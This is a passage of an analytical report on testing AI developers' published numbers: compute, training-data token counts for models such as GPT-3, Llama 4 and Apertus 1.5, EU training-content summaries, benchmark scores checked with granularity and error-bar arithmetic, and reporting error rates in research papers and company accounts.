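The hardware formula can easily go wrong, even when every input comes from a log. According to the detailed log, the larger model's second stage took 463 hours, in 65 segments. Each chip processed 562 tokens per second in the longest segment, but only about 354 on average over the whole stage, because the chips also spent time starting up, saving progress and stalling before failures. Using the longest segment's utilisation for all 463 hours would overstate the compute by about 59%, which is well outside the Commission's margin.

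The formula based on parameters and tokens has a different weakness. It ignores the work of relating each token to the others in a long text. In the smaller model's first stage, the logged speeds imply about 6.9 operations per parameter per token. When the developers trained it on texts of up to 262,144 tokens, the figure rose to about 32. The software may have counted some work that the model skipped, but a multiplier of 6 is clearly far too low for that phase. Long-text training made up about 6% of the smaller model's tokens and 17% of its GPU-hours.

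The Commission warns that its formula holds only for large models, but its definition of "large" looks mistaken. A footnote compares the number of parameters with one-twelfth of the text length. For 262,144 tokens, that is about 22,000 parameters, and any modern language model has many times more. The footnote probably should have referred to the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. Width is usually in the thousands, so long texts would trigger the warning.

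The total of 2.05 million GPU-hours also leaves out most of the compute that the Commission would count. It excludes post-training, evaluation and experiments, and the whole project had an allocation of 9 million GPU-hours, not counting idle time or related projects. Experiments and evaluation need not count under the Commission's rules, but the models' earlier training would. Apertus 1.5 started from the weights of Apertus 1.0, which the same project had trained on 15 trillion tokens. The larger model's new training took about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, bringing its cumulative total to about 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP before post-training. This is still below the threshold for systemic risk, but nearly eight times what a reader would calculate from the tokens in the new report's log.

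## Testing reported dataset sizes

A product check on compute takes the developer's token count as given, but that count can refer to several quantities. Raw text is everything the developer collected. Filtered text is what remains after the developer removes junk, personal data and pages it isn't allowed to use. Unique tokens are the filtered text with duplicates removed. Tokens seen are all the tokens the model processes in training, including repeats.

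The raw, filtered and training data for OpenAI's GPT-3 differed greatly in size. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl text were filtered to 570 gigabytes, or roughly 400 billion tokens. Four smaller sources brought the filtered total to 499 billion tokens. The model trained on 300 billion tokens because it used no more than half of the filtered Common Crawl text.

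One identity links the size of the sources to the tokens seen:

tokens seen = Σ (source size × passes over that source)

The number of passes over a source can be a fraction. At 0.44 passes, the model is trained on 44% of the source once. A tester who compares the total size of the sources with the number of tokens seen in training will therefore find a gap in almost any honest report.

### GPT-3's data table

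Brown and colleagues give the size of each source, its share of the training mix, and the number of passes over it. The table below adds the product of size and passes, and the share of 300 billion tokens that this implies:

| Source | Size (billion tokens) | Passes | Size × passes | Implied share | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 410 | 0.44 | 180.4 | 60.1% | 60% |
| WebText2 | 19 | 2.9 | 55.1 | 18.4% | 22% |
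| Books1 | 12 | 1.9 | 22.8 | 7.6% | 8% |
| Books2 | 55 | 0.43 | 23.7 | 7.9% | 8% |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 3.4 | 10.2 | 3.4% | 3% |
| Total | 499 | | 292.2 | 97.4% | 101% |

The reported shares add up to 101%, which passes because rounding five percentages can move their sum by up to 2.5 points. The product check fails for one source, WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Even if OpenAI rounded both the dataset's size and its number of passes down, the product would be at most 57.5 billion tokens, or 19.2% of the total. The reported 22% share requires at least 64.5 billion tokens.

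Adding up the products would have been a poor way to find this. Their sum is 8 billion tokens short of 300 billion, just outside a tolerance of three standard deviations, or about 7 billion. The total therefore narrowly fails, but only if 300 billion is an exact figure. If it is also rounded, rounding might explain the shortfall.

The other figures help identify the mistake. If the share should have been 18%, the shares would add up to only 97%, which is too low for rounding to explain. If the number of passes were wrong, the correct number would be about 3.5, slightly above the 3.4 maximum given in the table's caption. The remaining possibility is the size, which would have to be about 23 billion tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which first described WebText2, reported 22.9 billion. At 2.9 passes, that comes to 66 billion tokens, or 22%.

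OpenAI therefore probably calculated the share and the number of passes from the older count, then put a newer count in the size column. The count may have fallen because Brown and colleagues removed near-duplicate documents within and across their datasets, though this is a guess. The mistake had no obvious benefit for OpenAI, and it looks like sloppy reporting.

### Llama 4's three token counts

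Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), put the overall training mixture for the Llama 4 models at more than 30 trillion tokens. NVIDIA's copy of Meta's model card gives about 40 trillion for Scout and about 22 trillion for Maverick.

These figures are compatible if the mixture was a pool of just over 30 trillion tokens. Scout would have made about 1.3 passes over it and Maverick about 0.7. But "more than 30 trillion" might be a loose description of Scout's 40 trillion, or it might exclude the later "mid-training" that Meta describes separately. Meta doesn't report the size of each source or the number of passes, so readers can't use the identity to choose between these explanations.

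Using 30 trillion tokens instead of the model card's figures would make a compute estimate 25% too low for Scout and 36% too high for Maverick.

Meta's counts also combine text with images and video, and the number of tokens in an image depends on the tokenizer, the software that converts it into tokens. Xu and colleagues ran two versions of the same image tokenizer on 350 training images for Apertus 1.5. One produced an average of 8,372 tokens per image and the other 2,080. Two developers with the same images could therefore correctly report sizes that differ by a factor of four.

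### When the parts may exceed the total

*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on the first Apertus models, lists the datasets available in each of five training stages. They add up to 32.9 trillion tokens, but the models trained on 15 trillion. The gap of −17.9 trillion is not an error, because several datasets appear in more than one stage and, according to the table's caption, the models did not necessarily use all the data. The first stage, for example, had 8.6 trillion tokens available and used 5 trillion, or about 0.58 passes over the data. The lengths of the five stages (5, 4, 3, 1.5 and 1.5 trillion tokens) do add up to 15 trillion, so the summation test should use those figures.

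Overlapping sources are another legitimate reason. Two of the English datasets, FineWeb-Edu and FineWeb-HQ, come from the same web crawl through different quality filters, so a good page can be in both. For two sources, A and B:

unique tokens = A + B − overlap

If a developer does not report the overlap between sources, the summation test can only set limits on the unique total, which can't be smaller than the largest source or larger than the sum of all of them. In the third stage, FineWeb-HQ had 4.1 trillion tokens and the version of FineWeb-Edu had 1.2 trillion, so the two held between 4.1 and 5.3 trillion unique tokens. A reported total of 6 trillion would be impossible, but any total within the limits would pass.

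The ordinary test works again if developers remove duplicates across all their sources before counting. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes doing this for a large collection of openly licensed text. Its developers treated two documents as duplicates if they shared more than 90% of their 20-word sequences (strictly, sequences of 20 units of text). When a document appears in two sources, the developer has to decide which source keeps it. That choice affects the size reported for each source but not the total.

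Removing duplicates does not stop a model from rereading text. The project trained one model, Comma, on 1 trillion tokens and a second version on 2 trillion by going through the same mixture about twice. The number of training steps gives an independent route to the tokens seen:

tokens seen = steps × sequences per step × tokens per sequence

The smaller run had 478,000 steps of 512 sequences, each 4,096 tokens long, which comes to 1.002 trillion tokens. The larger run had 239,000 steps of 2,048 sequences of the same length, or 2.005 trillion tokens. The reported dataset sizes for both runs pass the test.

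The developers aimed for at most six passes over any source per trillion tokens, so a two-trillion-token run should make at most 12, but they report up to 16. The final phase of training, which used only high-quality sources, probably accounts for the extra passes.

### A full test of Apertus 1.5

Apertus 1.5 has unusually complete data tables. Xu and colleagues continued training the two original Apertus models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on text, images and audio. The figures below are in billions of tokens, and the image and audio columns include captions and transcripts where the developers used them:

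| Model and stage | Images | Audio | Text only | Sum | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, unpaired data | 367 | 110 | 328 | 805 | 806 |
| 8B, paired data | 852 | 89 | 1,861 | 2,802 | 2,802 |
| 8B, cooldown | 78 | 95 | 230 | 403 | 403 |
| 70B, unpaired data | 49 | 52 | 301 | 402 | 403 |
| 70B, paired data | 512 | 90 | 606 | 1,208 | 1,208 |
| 70B, cooldown | 107 | 92 | 204 | 403 | 403 |

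Rounding can explain a gap of up to 2 billion tokens, so all six rows pass. The report also gives each entry as a percentage of its row, and all 18 percentages agree with the token counts after rounding. The stages add up to 4.01 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 2.01 trillion for the larger, consistent with the 4 trillion and 2 trillion in the report's abstract.

The identity also applies to the images available for the paired stage. The report gives their size as about 850 billion tokens for the smaller model and 534 billion for the larger. The smaller model therefore made almost exactly one pass over its images, and the larger made 0.96. This fits the developers' explanation that they stopped the larger run before it had used all its image and audio data, because another project needed the chips.

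The report lists 16 text sources and their shares of the mixture. The shares add up to 100.1% in the first two stages and 100.0% in the cooldown. Fine-tuning data made up 1.2% of the cooldown text, which would be 2.8 billion tokens for the smaller model; the report gives "roughly 3B".

In the table of text examples for fine-tuning, the 32 sources add up exactly to the six reported subtotals, and these add up to the reported total of 3,707,851. The table and the prose differ on one source, Toucan, a dataset about using software tools. The table gives 117,586 examples and the prose gives 119,287. The table counts examples after filtering, so the higher number may be an earlier count.

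Token totals can also include tokens that the model did not learn to predict. In training the original Apertus models, about one token in 50 was not used as a prediction target, to discourage the models from memorising text. One-fiftieth of 15 trillion is 0.3 trillion, the number that *Apertus* reports. In Apertus 1.5, image and audio tokens were prediction targets only in the unpaired stage. For some artificial exercises on long texts, Xu and colleagues count the whole document in the token total, but estimate that the model learned to predict well under 1% of it.

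Tables this consistent can still describe the planned data mixture instead of the one used. Xu and colleagues threw away their first attempt at the smaller model's opening stage partly because the mixture had silently left out the high-quality English web pages, mathematics and code. The launch scripts had found only some of the files, which were scattered across personal directories. If the developers had published the intended shares for that run, the table would have added up to 100% and been badly wrong. One symptom of the error was the model's poor results on text, which a summation test does not check.

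A smaller version of this problem remained in the final run. Near the end of the larger model's cooldown, some datasets ran out and the actual mixture drifted from its target. If the published shares are the targets, they are slightly wrong for that stage. A log of the tokens drawn from each source would show the actual shares.

### The EU's size bands

The public summary that the AI Act requires contains far less to test. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) asks for the size of the data after processing and before training, in one of three bands for each type of content:

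| Content | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio or video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |

The middle band for text covers a factor of 10,000. GPT-3's 499 billion tokens would fall in it, and so would a dataset 20 times larger or 400 times smaller. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one training pass over the data could take anywhere from 6 × 10²⁰ to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers may also leave out "dynamic datasets", which might explain a total that falls in the wrong band.

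The European Commission says it had to balance transparency against trade secrets, so it does not require developers to disclose the exact mix of sources. That aim is reasonable, but the size bands are much wider than that balance requires. Splitting the middle band at 100 billion and 1 trillion tokens would reveal very little about a developer's methods.

The template does allow one indirect check. Developers must name every public dataset that makes up more than 3% of their public data of that type. No more than 33 datasets can each exceed 3%, and if the processed size of a listed dataset is known, the developer's public data of that type must total less than about 33 times that size. Developers can also list smaller datasets voluntarily, and the size limit does not hold for those.

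### Apertus's 17 trillion tokens

The template lets developers add an approximate size, and the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) does so for Apertus 1.5. It ticks the highest band for text and gives 17 trillion tokens. It names the main datasets without their sizes, so a reader has to reconstruct the total from the technical reports. In trillions of tokens seen before long-context training and fine-tuning, this gives:

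| | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Original Apertus training | 15 | 15 |
| Added text | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Added images and audio | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Text total | 17.4 | 16.1 |
| Total for all content | 19.0 | 17.0 |

The totals for all content match the model card, Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, which gives 19 trillion for the smaller model and 17 trillion for the larger. The summary's 17 trillion could be either the smaller model's text total or the larger model's total for all content. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025), which describes a search index covering part of the original data, gives 15.2 trillion instead of 15. With that figure, the smaller model's text total would round to 18 trillion, and only the larger model's total for all content would still round to 17.

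The institute therefore probably filled the text row with the larger model's total for all content. If so, it overstated that model's text by about 0.9 trillion tokens and used the same number for another model that was trained on more data.

Either way, 17 trillion seems to be the number of tokens processed during training, but the figure for the template should be the size of the data before training. Counting each original dataset once, and only the largest version where one is a subset of another, gives roughly 14.7 trillion tokens. The text added in Apertus 1.5 could have contributed at most 1.3 trillion more, because nearly half of it came from DCLM-Edu, a dataset the original models had already used. That makes about 16 trillion tokens before counting fine-tuning data, and less after removing the overlaps. The highest band is probably still correct.

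A larger problem is that the summary's list of datasets omits FineWeb-Edu and FineWeb-HQ, the main English sources for the first 12 trillion tokens of the original training. The six large text datasets it names all contributed to the new training, so the list seems to cover only the new data, while the total includes the original training as well. If the institute had counted only the new data in the total, the text would have come to between 1 and 3 trillion tokens, in the middle band.

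Applying the 3% rule suggests the same mismatch. A list that matched the stated total would have to include the first-stage version of FineWeb-Edu, which had 4.8 trillion tokens, or 28% of that total. The list does include Multi_Legal_Pile, a collection of legal texts, although it supplied only about 22 billion tokens of the smaller model's new training. The institute may have added it voluntarily because the project emphasised legal text. None of this looks like concealment, because the summary also links to a full list of datasets.

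AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an assessment by the Dublin group that graded the EU summaries, gave this one 100% for consistency and 54% for transparency overall. The low mark is largely due to a different omission, as the institute ticked a box saying it had used crawlers but gave no details of what they collected. Xu and colleagues describe downloading images from web addresses listed in public datasets, which may be what the box refers to. If the crawlers collected anything else, the list of sources is missing a category, and a summation test can't detect that without the sources' sizes.

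## Testing reported evaluation results

Evaluation scores are averages, so a tester can't check them by simply adding them up. For example, a model's scores of 80% in history and 60% in chemistry don't sum to its overall score. The tester can instead check whether the counts of each outcome add up to the number of items, whether the overall score is the right average of the category scores, whether the score is possible for that many items, and whether the error bars are the right size.

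### Accounting for every item

Each item in a benchmark should have exactly one outcome, so the counts should satisfy:

passed + failed + refused + timed out = number of items

Refusals matter more than they used to. Anthropic's Claude Fable models decline some tasks related to biology or cybersecurity, and an evaluator can arrange for another model to take over when this happens, which is called a fallback. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a report from an independent evaluator, gives the number of tasks that involved a fallback on two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SRE Bench. It also gives the score with and without credit for those tasks. Converting the percentages to counts fills in the rest:

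| Outcome | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SRE Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without fallback | 211 | 28 |
| Failed without fallback | 33 | 39 |
| Passed with fallback | 16 | 32 |
| Failed with fallback | 7 | 163 |
| Total | 267 | 262 |

Both columns pass the test because every published percentage matches a whole number of tasks and none of the inferred counts is negative. The figures would have been impossible if removing credit for the 23 fallback tasks on Terminal-Bench had reduced the model's passes by 30.

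But the word "tasks" may be wrong. According to *Section 6*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks. Three times 89 is 267, so Vals AI probably ran each task three times. That wouldn't change the score, but it would affect the error bars.

The SRE Bench counts also show how much a score depends on which items it covers. The model and its fallbacks passed 60 of 262 tasks, or 22.9%. Counting fallbacks as failures gives 28 of 262, or 10.7%. Leaving out the tasks that went to a fallback gives 28 of 67, or 41.8%. A developer that ran only the tasks its model attempted could report 41.8%, and a reader would need the item count to notice.

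A correct percentage can also be attached to the wrong total. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for mistakes in published AI papers. According to the abstract, the system could propose a correct fix for 75.8% of the identified mistakes. In the body of the paper, the system proposed fixes for 207 of 240 confirmed mistakes, and 157 of those fixes were right. That is 75.8% of the proposed fixes, but 65.4% of the mistakes.

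### Weighted and unweighted averages

If every item counts equally, the overall score is the average of the category scores, weighted by the number of items in each:

overall score = Σ (items in category × category score) / total items

Suppose a benchmark has 800 science questions and 200 history questions, and a model gets 60% of the science questions and 90% of the history questions right. Its overall score is 66%, because it answered 660 of 1,000 questions correctly, but the unweighted average of the two category scores is 75%. Some benchmarks use the unweighted average, often called a macro-average, so that large categories don't dominate. A tester who doesn't know which method the developer used should try both before calling a mismatch an error.

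Bianchi and colleagues' results pass the summation test when the average is weighted by the number of papers from each venue. They found an average of 4.49 mistakes per paper in 1,600 papers from the ICLR conference, 4.68 in 500 from NeurIPS, and 5.28 in 400 from the journal TMLR. The weighted average is 4.65, and they reported 4.66, a difference that rounding can explain. The unweighted average would be 4.82.

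A weighted average can't be higher than the highest value being averaged or lower than the lowest. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) applies this to models that sort cases into two groups, such as sick and healthy. Sensitivity is the share of sick people the model identifies as sick, and specificity is the share of healthy people it identifies as healthy. Accuracy, the share of all cases it gets right, is a weighted average of the two. One influential paper on skin cancer nevertheless reported an accuracy higher than both.

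The weights can also reveal which data the researchers tested on. Another study predicted premature births from a dataset with 38 positive cases and 262 negative ones. The paper reported a sensitivity of 91.39%, a specificity of 97.33% and an accuracy of 94.47%. Weighting the first two figures by 38 and 262 gives an accuracy of 96.6%, which doesn't match. But the paper also mentioned creating artificial positive cases to bring the positive total to 244, and weighting by 244 and 262 gives the reported 94.47%. The researchers had probably tested their model partly on artificial cases that closely resembled the model's training data, which would explain why it did so well. Fazekas and Kovács reached the same conclusion more rigorously. They tried all 918 ways of dividing the original data into five test groups and found that none could produce the reported scores. Their free software, *mlscorecheck*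 (2023), automates such tests for 20 common measures.

### Scores that are impossible for the number of items

Nick Brown and James Heathers devised the granularity check, GRIM ("granularity-related inconsistency of means"), for psychology papers. If 20 people each give a whole-number rating, the sum of their ratings is a whole number. The average must therefore be a multiple of 1/20, or 0.05, so it cannot be 3.47.

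Benchmark scores can also be checked with arithmetic. GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, has 198 questions. A model that gets 174 right scores 87.9%, and one that gets 175 right scores 88.4%, so a single run can't produce a score of 88.1%.

The power of the check is the chance that it would catch a score someone had made up at random. There are 1,001 possible scores with one decimal place, from 0.0% to 100.0%. One run of 198 questions can produce only 199 of them, so about 80% of made-up scores would be impossible. Averaging several runs makes more scores possible, because four runs produce 792 answers and so 793 possible totals. In general, for a score with *d* decimal places:

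share of scores that are impossible ≈ 1 − (items × runs) / 10^(d + 2)

When the result is zero or less, every score is possible and the check has no power. For GPQA Diamond:

| Runs averaged | Answers | Impossible scores, one decimal | Impossible scores, two decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | 80% | 98% |
| 2 | 396 | 60% | 96% |
| 4 | 792 | 21% | 92% |
| 5 | 990 | 1% | 90% |
| 6 | 1,188 | 0% | 88% |

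Averaging more runs is good practice, but it almost eliminates the check unless the developer also publishes a second decimal place.

GRIM can sometimes reveal that a developer skipped items. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, every score from a single run is a multiple of 0.2%, so the digit after the decimal point is always even. Suppose a developer could run only 477 of the tasks and its model passed 400. The score would be 83.9%, which is impossible on 500 tasks. Counting the 23 missing tasks as failures would give 80.0%.

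The check needs whole-number data and a known number of items, as *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) emphasises. It doesn't work if a benchmark gives fractional credit or weights some questions more than others, unless the tester knows the scoring rules. Scores exactly halfway between two rounded values also need care, since 5 out of 16 is 31.25%, which one program may round to 31.3% and another to 31.2%.

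### Applying the check to scores from 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 came out in May. jc-aiwiki's *claude opus 4 8* reproduces its main results table, in which Anthropic's scores are averages over five trials unless noted otherwise and competitors' scores come from their own publications. The table below tests some of these scores, along with two GPQA Diamond results from other sources:

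| Model and benchmark | Score | Items × runs | Nearest possible scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, GPQA Diamond | 94.55% | 198 × 5 | 936/990 = 94.55% | Pass |
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPQA Diamond | 93.6% | 198 × 5 | 927/990 = 93.64% | Pass, but almost any score would |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 74.6% | 89 × 5 | 332/445 = 74.61% | Pass |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 66.1% | 89 × 5 | 294/445 = 66.07% | Pass |
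| Claude Opus 4.8, USAMO 2026 | 96.7% | 42 points × 5 | 203/210 = 96.67% | Pass |
| Claude Opus 4.7, USAMO 2026 | 69.3% | 42 points × 5 | 145/210 = 69.05%; 146/210 = 69.52% | Fail |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPQA Diamond | 94.3% | 198 × unknown | 560/594 = 94.28%, with three runs | Not testable |
| Claude Fable 5 with fallback, GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 198 × unknown | 369/396 = 93.18%, with two runs | Not testable |

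The Mythos Preview result is the most informative pass, because 90% of made-up two-decimal scores would have failed. The Terminal-Bench scores pass a weaker test, because about 55% of one-decimal scores are impossible with 445 attempts (five at each of 89 tasks). The table also lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 78.2% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 70.3%, which fit 348 and 313 successes. Four made-up one-decimal scores would all fit only about 4% of the time. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 hit a safety refusal in 20.9% of its Terminal-Bench trials, which fits 93 out of 445.

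The score that fails the test is 69.3% on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, which has six problems worth seven points each. Five attempts would be worth 210 points, and no whole number of points out of 210 rounds to 69.3%. Most likely, Anthropic used a different procedure for this benchmark. Averaging over eight or ten attempts would fit both olympiad scores, and averaging the marks of several graders might too. A footnote in the original may explain it. The failure is a reason to ask Anthropic how it calculated the score, but it is weak evidence that the score is wrong.

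Gemini's score can't come from one or two runs, but it could come from three, four or five. A tester who assumed a single run would wrongly conclude that Google had published an impossible score.

*Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports the Claude Fable 5 result from Vals AI's tests. The score is impossible for a single run but possible for two runs, or another even number. Counting refusals as failures lowers it to 55.56%, so about 40% of the correct answers involved the fallback model. Both percentages are arithmetically sound, but a reader who saw only the first would badly overestimate what Fable 5 could do alone.

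Many other scores can't be tested. Vals AI's overall index for Fable 5.1 falls from 67.87% to 66.85% when fallbacks count as failures, but checking this requires the score and weight of every benchmark in the index. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) includes an audit form with separate codes for results that are inconsistent, not reported, or not assessable. Anyone surveying system cards should also use separate codes, because counting untestable scores as passes would understate the error rate.

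These checks can miss errors, as Anthropic's corrections to its own results show. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered two scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online. One fell from 83.97% to 83.73% because three answers no longer counted as correct. The other fell from 86.81% to 86.57% after Anthropic flagged 11 answers, eight of which stayed correct. The two corrections are consistent because each removed three correct answers and lowered the score by 0.24 percentage points. They also imply a benchmark of about 1,200 to 1,300 questions. But GRIM could not have flagged the old scores, because they were just as possible as the new ones.

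Anthropic also corrected the model's score on MMMU-Pro, which tests understanding of images, from 70.7% to 70.6%. In the system card for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic replaced scores on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test, with scores on the semi-private ones. This was a boundary error, in which accurate scores described the wrong set of items. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 corrected charts that had the wrong model's name on them, which an arithmetic check would not have found either.

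### Checking the error bars

When each item is simply right or wrong, the standard error of a score is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here *p* is the score as a fraction and *n* is the number of items. For Mythos Preview's 94.55% on 198 questions, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. A developer that reported a much smaller one for a single run would have made a mistake or measured something else.

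Repeated runs make the standard error harder to calculate. Running the same 198 questions five times produces 990 answers, and using 990 in the formula gives a standard error of 0.7 points. But the model still faced only 198 different questions, and if it gets the same ones wrong every time, the extra runs add no information about how it would do on others. The right standard error is between 0.7 and 1.6 points, depending on how consistent its answers are. An error bar of 0.3 points could only describe how much the score varies from one set of runs to the next. The same problem affects Vals AI's 85.02% on Terminal-Bench. Treating the 267 attempts as separate tasks gives a standard error of 2.2 points, while counting only the 89 different tasks gives 3.8.

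Testers can also check whether chance explains the spread between runs, if they know the number of tasks. *Section 6* reports that results on a version of SWE-bench with images ranged from 56.4% to 61.4% between trials. On 500 tasks, chance could produce a standard deviation of up to 2.2 points between runs, so a five-point range over five trials would be unremarkable. On 5,000 tasks, the limit would be 0.7 points, and the same range would need another explanation.

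jc-aiwiki's copy of the Opus 4.8 table has no error bars to check, but the formula still helps in reading it. Opus 4.8 scored 93.6% on GPQA Diamond and its predecessor 94.2%. The standard error of each score could be as high as 1.7 points, so the table is poor evidence that the newer model is worse at science. Because both models answered the same questions, comparing them question by question would give a more precise answer, but that requires the individual results.

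For an average count rather than a percentage, the standard error is roughly √(mean / n), if mistakes occur independently. Bianchi and colleagues found an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper across 2,500 papers, so the standard error should be about 0.04, which is what they report.

### How common numerical errors are in published papers

The largest surveys come from psychology, where the program statcheck looks for errors in p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Psychology papers usually report the p-value with a test statistic and its degrees of freedom, a number related to the sample size. The test statistic and degrees of freedom determine the p-value, so statcheck can recalculate it.

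Statcheck allows for rounding, much as a summation test does. Suppose a paper reports a test statistic of 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom and a p-value below 0.05. Statcheck accepts the result because, although a statistic of exactly 2.0 gives a p-value of 0.055, the reported 2.0 could have been rounded from 2.05, which gives 0.0498.

Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight journals. A decade later, Etemady and Roettger (2025), in *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental linguistics*, repeated the exercise on 13,065 articles from 13 linguistics journals. The results were strikingly similar:

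| | Psychology, 1985–2013 | Linguistics, 2000–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles with results statcheck could read | 16,695 | 6,268 |
| P-values checked | 258,105 | 82,991 |
| Inconsistent p-values | 9.7% | 12.6% |
| P-values on the wrong side of 0.05 | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Articles with at least one inconsistency | 49.6% | 49% |
| Articles with at least one on the wrong side of 0.05 | 12.9% | 12% |

As with the oil companies' emissions, the rate per document is much higher than the rate per figure.

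Errors that changed whether a result was significant tended to favour the researchers. In psychology, 1.56% of p-values reported as significant were wrongly classified, compared with 0.97% of those reported as non-significant. In linguistics, 68% of these errors made a non-significant result look significant. Nuijten and colleagues suggest that researchers may round p-values down on purpose, fail to double-check results they expected, or find it easier to publish errors that produce a significant result.

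Statcheck is a limited model for AI because it reads only results in a standard format and usually misses tables, where developers put most of their scores. In 49 articles that people had checked by hand, it read 67.5% of the results and found 7.2% of them inconsistent, compared with 4.3% by hand. Much of the difference arose because statcheck counted "p = .000" as an error. *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell* (2024) supports complete and consistent reporting but argues that a tool promoted as a spellchecker should handle every type of error.

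Bianchi and colleagues provide the broadest count of mistakes in AI papers. They used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 papers, with a second pass to remove false alarms. The system flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, and the average number flagged per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Most of the flagged mistakes were faulty mathematics or incorrect explanations. Only 9.3% were in tables or figures, about 0.4 per paper, and these included wrong captions as well as wrong numbers. One paper gave 500 optimisation steps in its text and 1,000 in its table.

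The researchers reviewed 316 of the flagged mistakes by hand and confirmed 263 (83%). To see how much the system missed, they planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers. It found 60% of them on average, and 62% of those in tables and figures. Adjusting for false alarms and missed errors gives roughly 0.6 table or figure mistakes per paper. This is a crude estimate because the papers they reviewed by hand all contained at least one mistake the system had flagged as serious. It also can't be compared directly with statcheck's rates, which are per reported result.

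Smaller studies of machine-learning scores found higher rates of inconsistency. Fazekas and Kovács describe their earlier analysis of 100 papers on finding blood vessels in images of the retina. Some researchers had counted the empty border around each image, which is easy to classify and raises accuracy, while others had left it out. About 30% of the scores were consistent with neither approach.

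In *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) cite a previous audit in which 22 of 49 papers (45%) contained demonstrable errors. Their own audit found 427 problems in 101 papers, but these were weaknesses in design and reporting, such as missing code, so the count doesn't measure how often papers contain arithmetic errors. They also write that Fazekas and Kovács found inconsistencies in about 30% of papers, but that figure appears to refer to scores rather than papers.

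A table in Destefanis and colleagues' audit fails a granularity check. It lists how many of 97 papers used each performance measure, and gives 17 papers, or 16.8%, for one of them. Seventeen out of 97 is 17.5%. The reported 16.8% is 17 out of 101, the number of papers in the whole audit. The percentages for the other named measures are correct, so someone probably used the wrong total for that row. The mistake doesn't affect the paper's conclusions.

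A table can pass every check and still differ from the results behind it. *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (2026) compared tables in software engineering papers with the output of the original researchers' code. It found 20 mismatches in 13 papers, or 57% of the papers studied, although reviewers had awarded all 13 a badge for reusable code and data. Four of the mismatches were rounding errors, and those researchers confirmed 14 of the other 16.

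Missing information is even harder to detect. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer found 71 errors, and together they found 93. The seven errors they all missed were deletions from the original papers.

Routine checking seems to reduce errors that software can find. *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline* compared more than 7,000 articles from two psychology journals that adopted statcheck and two similar journals that did not. Inconsistencies fell considerably faster in the journals that used it. The journals did not adopt it at random, so other changes may explain part of the difference. Checking is also cheap, at less than $0.50 per paper with Bianchi and colleagues' system.

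## What a failure or a pass says about honesty

A failed summation test shows that a report contains a mistake, or that its total and parts cover different things. Readers may also suspect that a developer whose GPU-hours don't add up might be misleading them about something more important. Financial accounting is the best place to check this suspicion, because researchers can compare many years of company accounts with records of which companies later corrected their figures or faced action for fraud.

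### Failed sums in company accounts

In 2009, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, began collecting accounts in XBRL format. *Does it add up?* (Debreceny, Farewell and colleagues, 2010) tested the first filings from 400 large companies and found that a quarter contained a figure that did not match the sum of its parts.

The main cause was confusion over plus and minus signs. XBRL already treats costs as an amount to subtract, so a company should enter them as a positive number. If a company with revenue of 100 and costs of 60 enters the costs as −60, the sum gives a profit of 160 instead of the reported 40. The gap is 120, twice the costs. The company gains nothing from this, because its reported profit is still 40.

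*Assault on Poor Financial Hygiene in XBRL-based Financial Statements* (2024), a practitioner's blog post, gives a lower rate for later filings. It reports checks made between 2013 and 2018 of basic relationships, such as whether assets equal liabilities plus equity. In the last count, about 10% of reports had an error. XBRL International's *Why Tagging Errors mean Trouble* cites a 34% rate for SEC filings, but that includes every kind of error in the machine-readable data.

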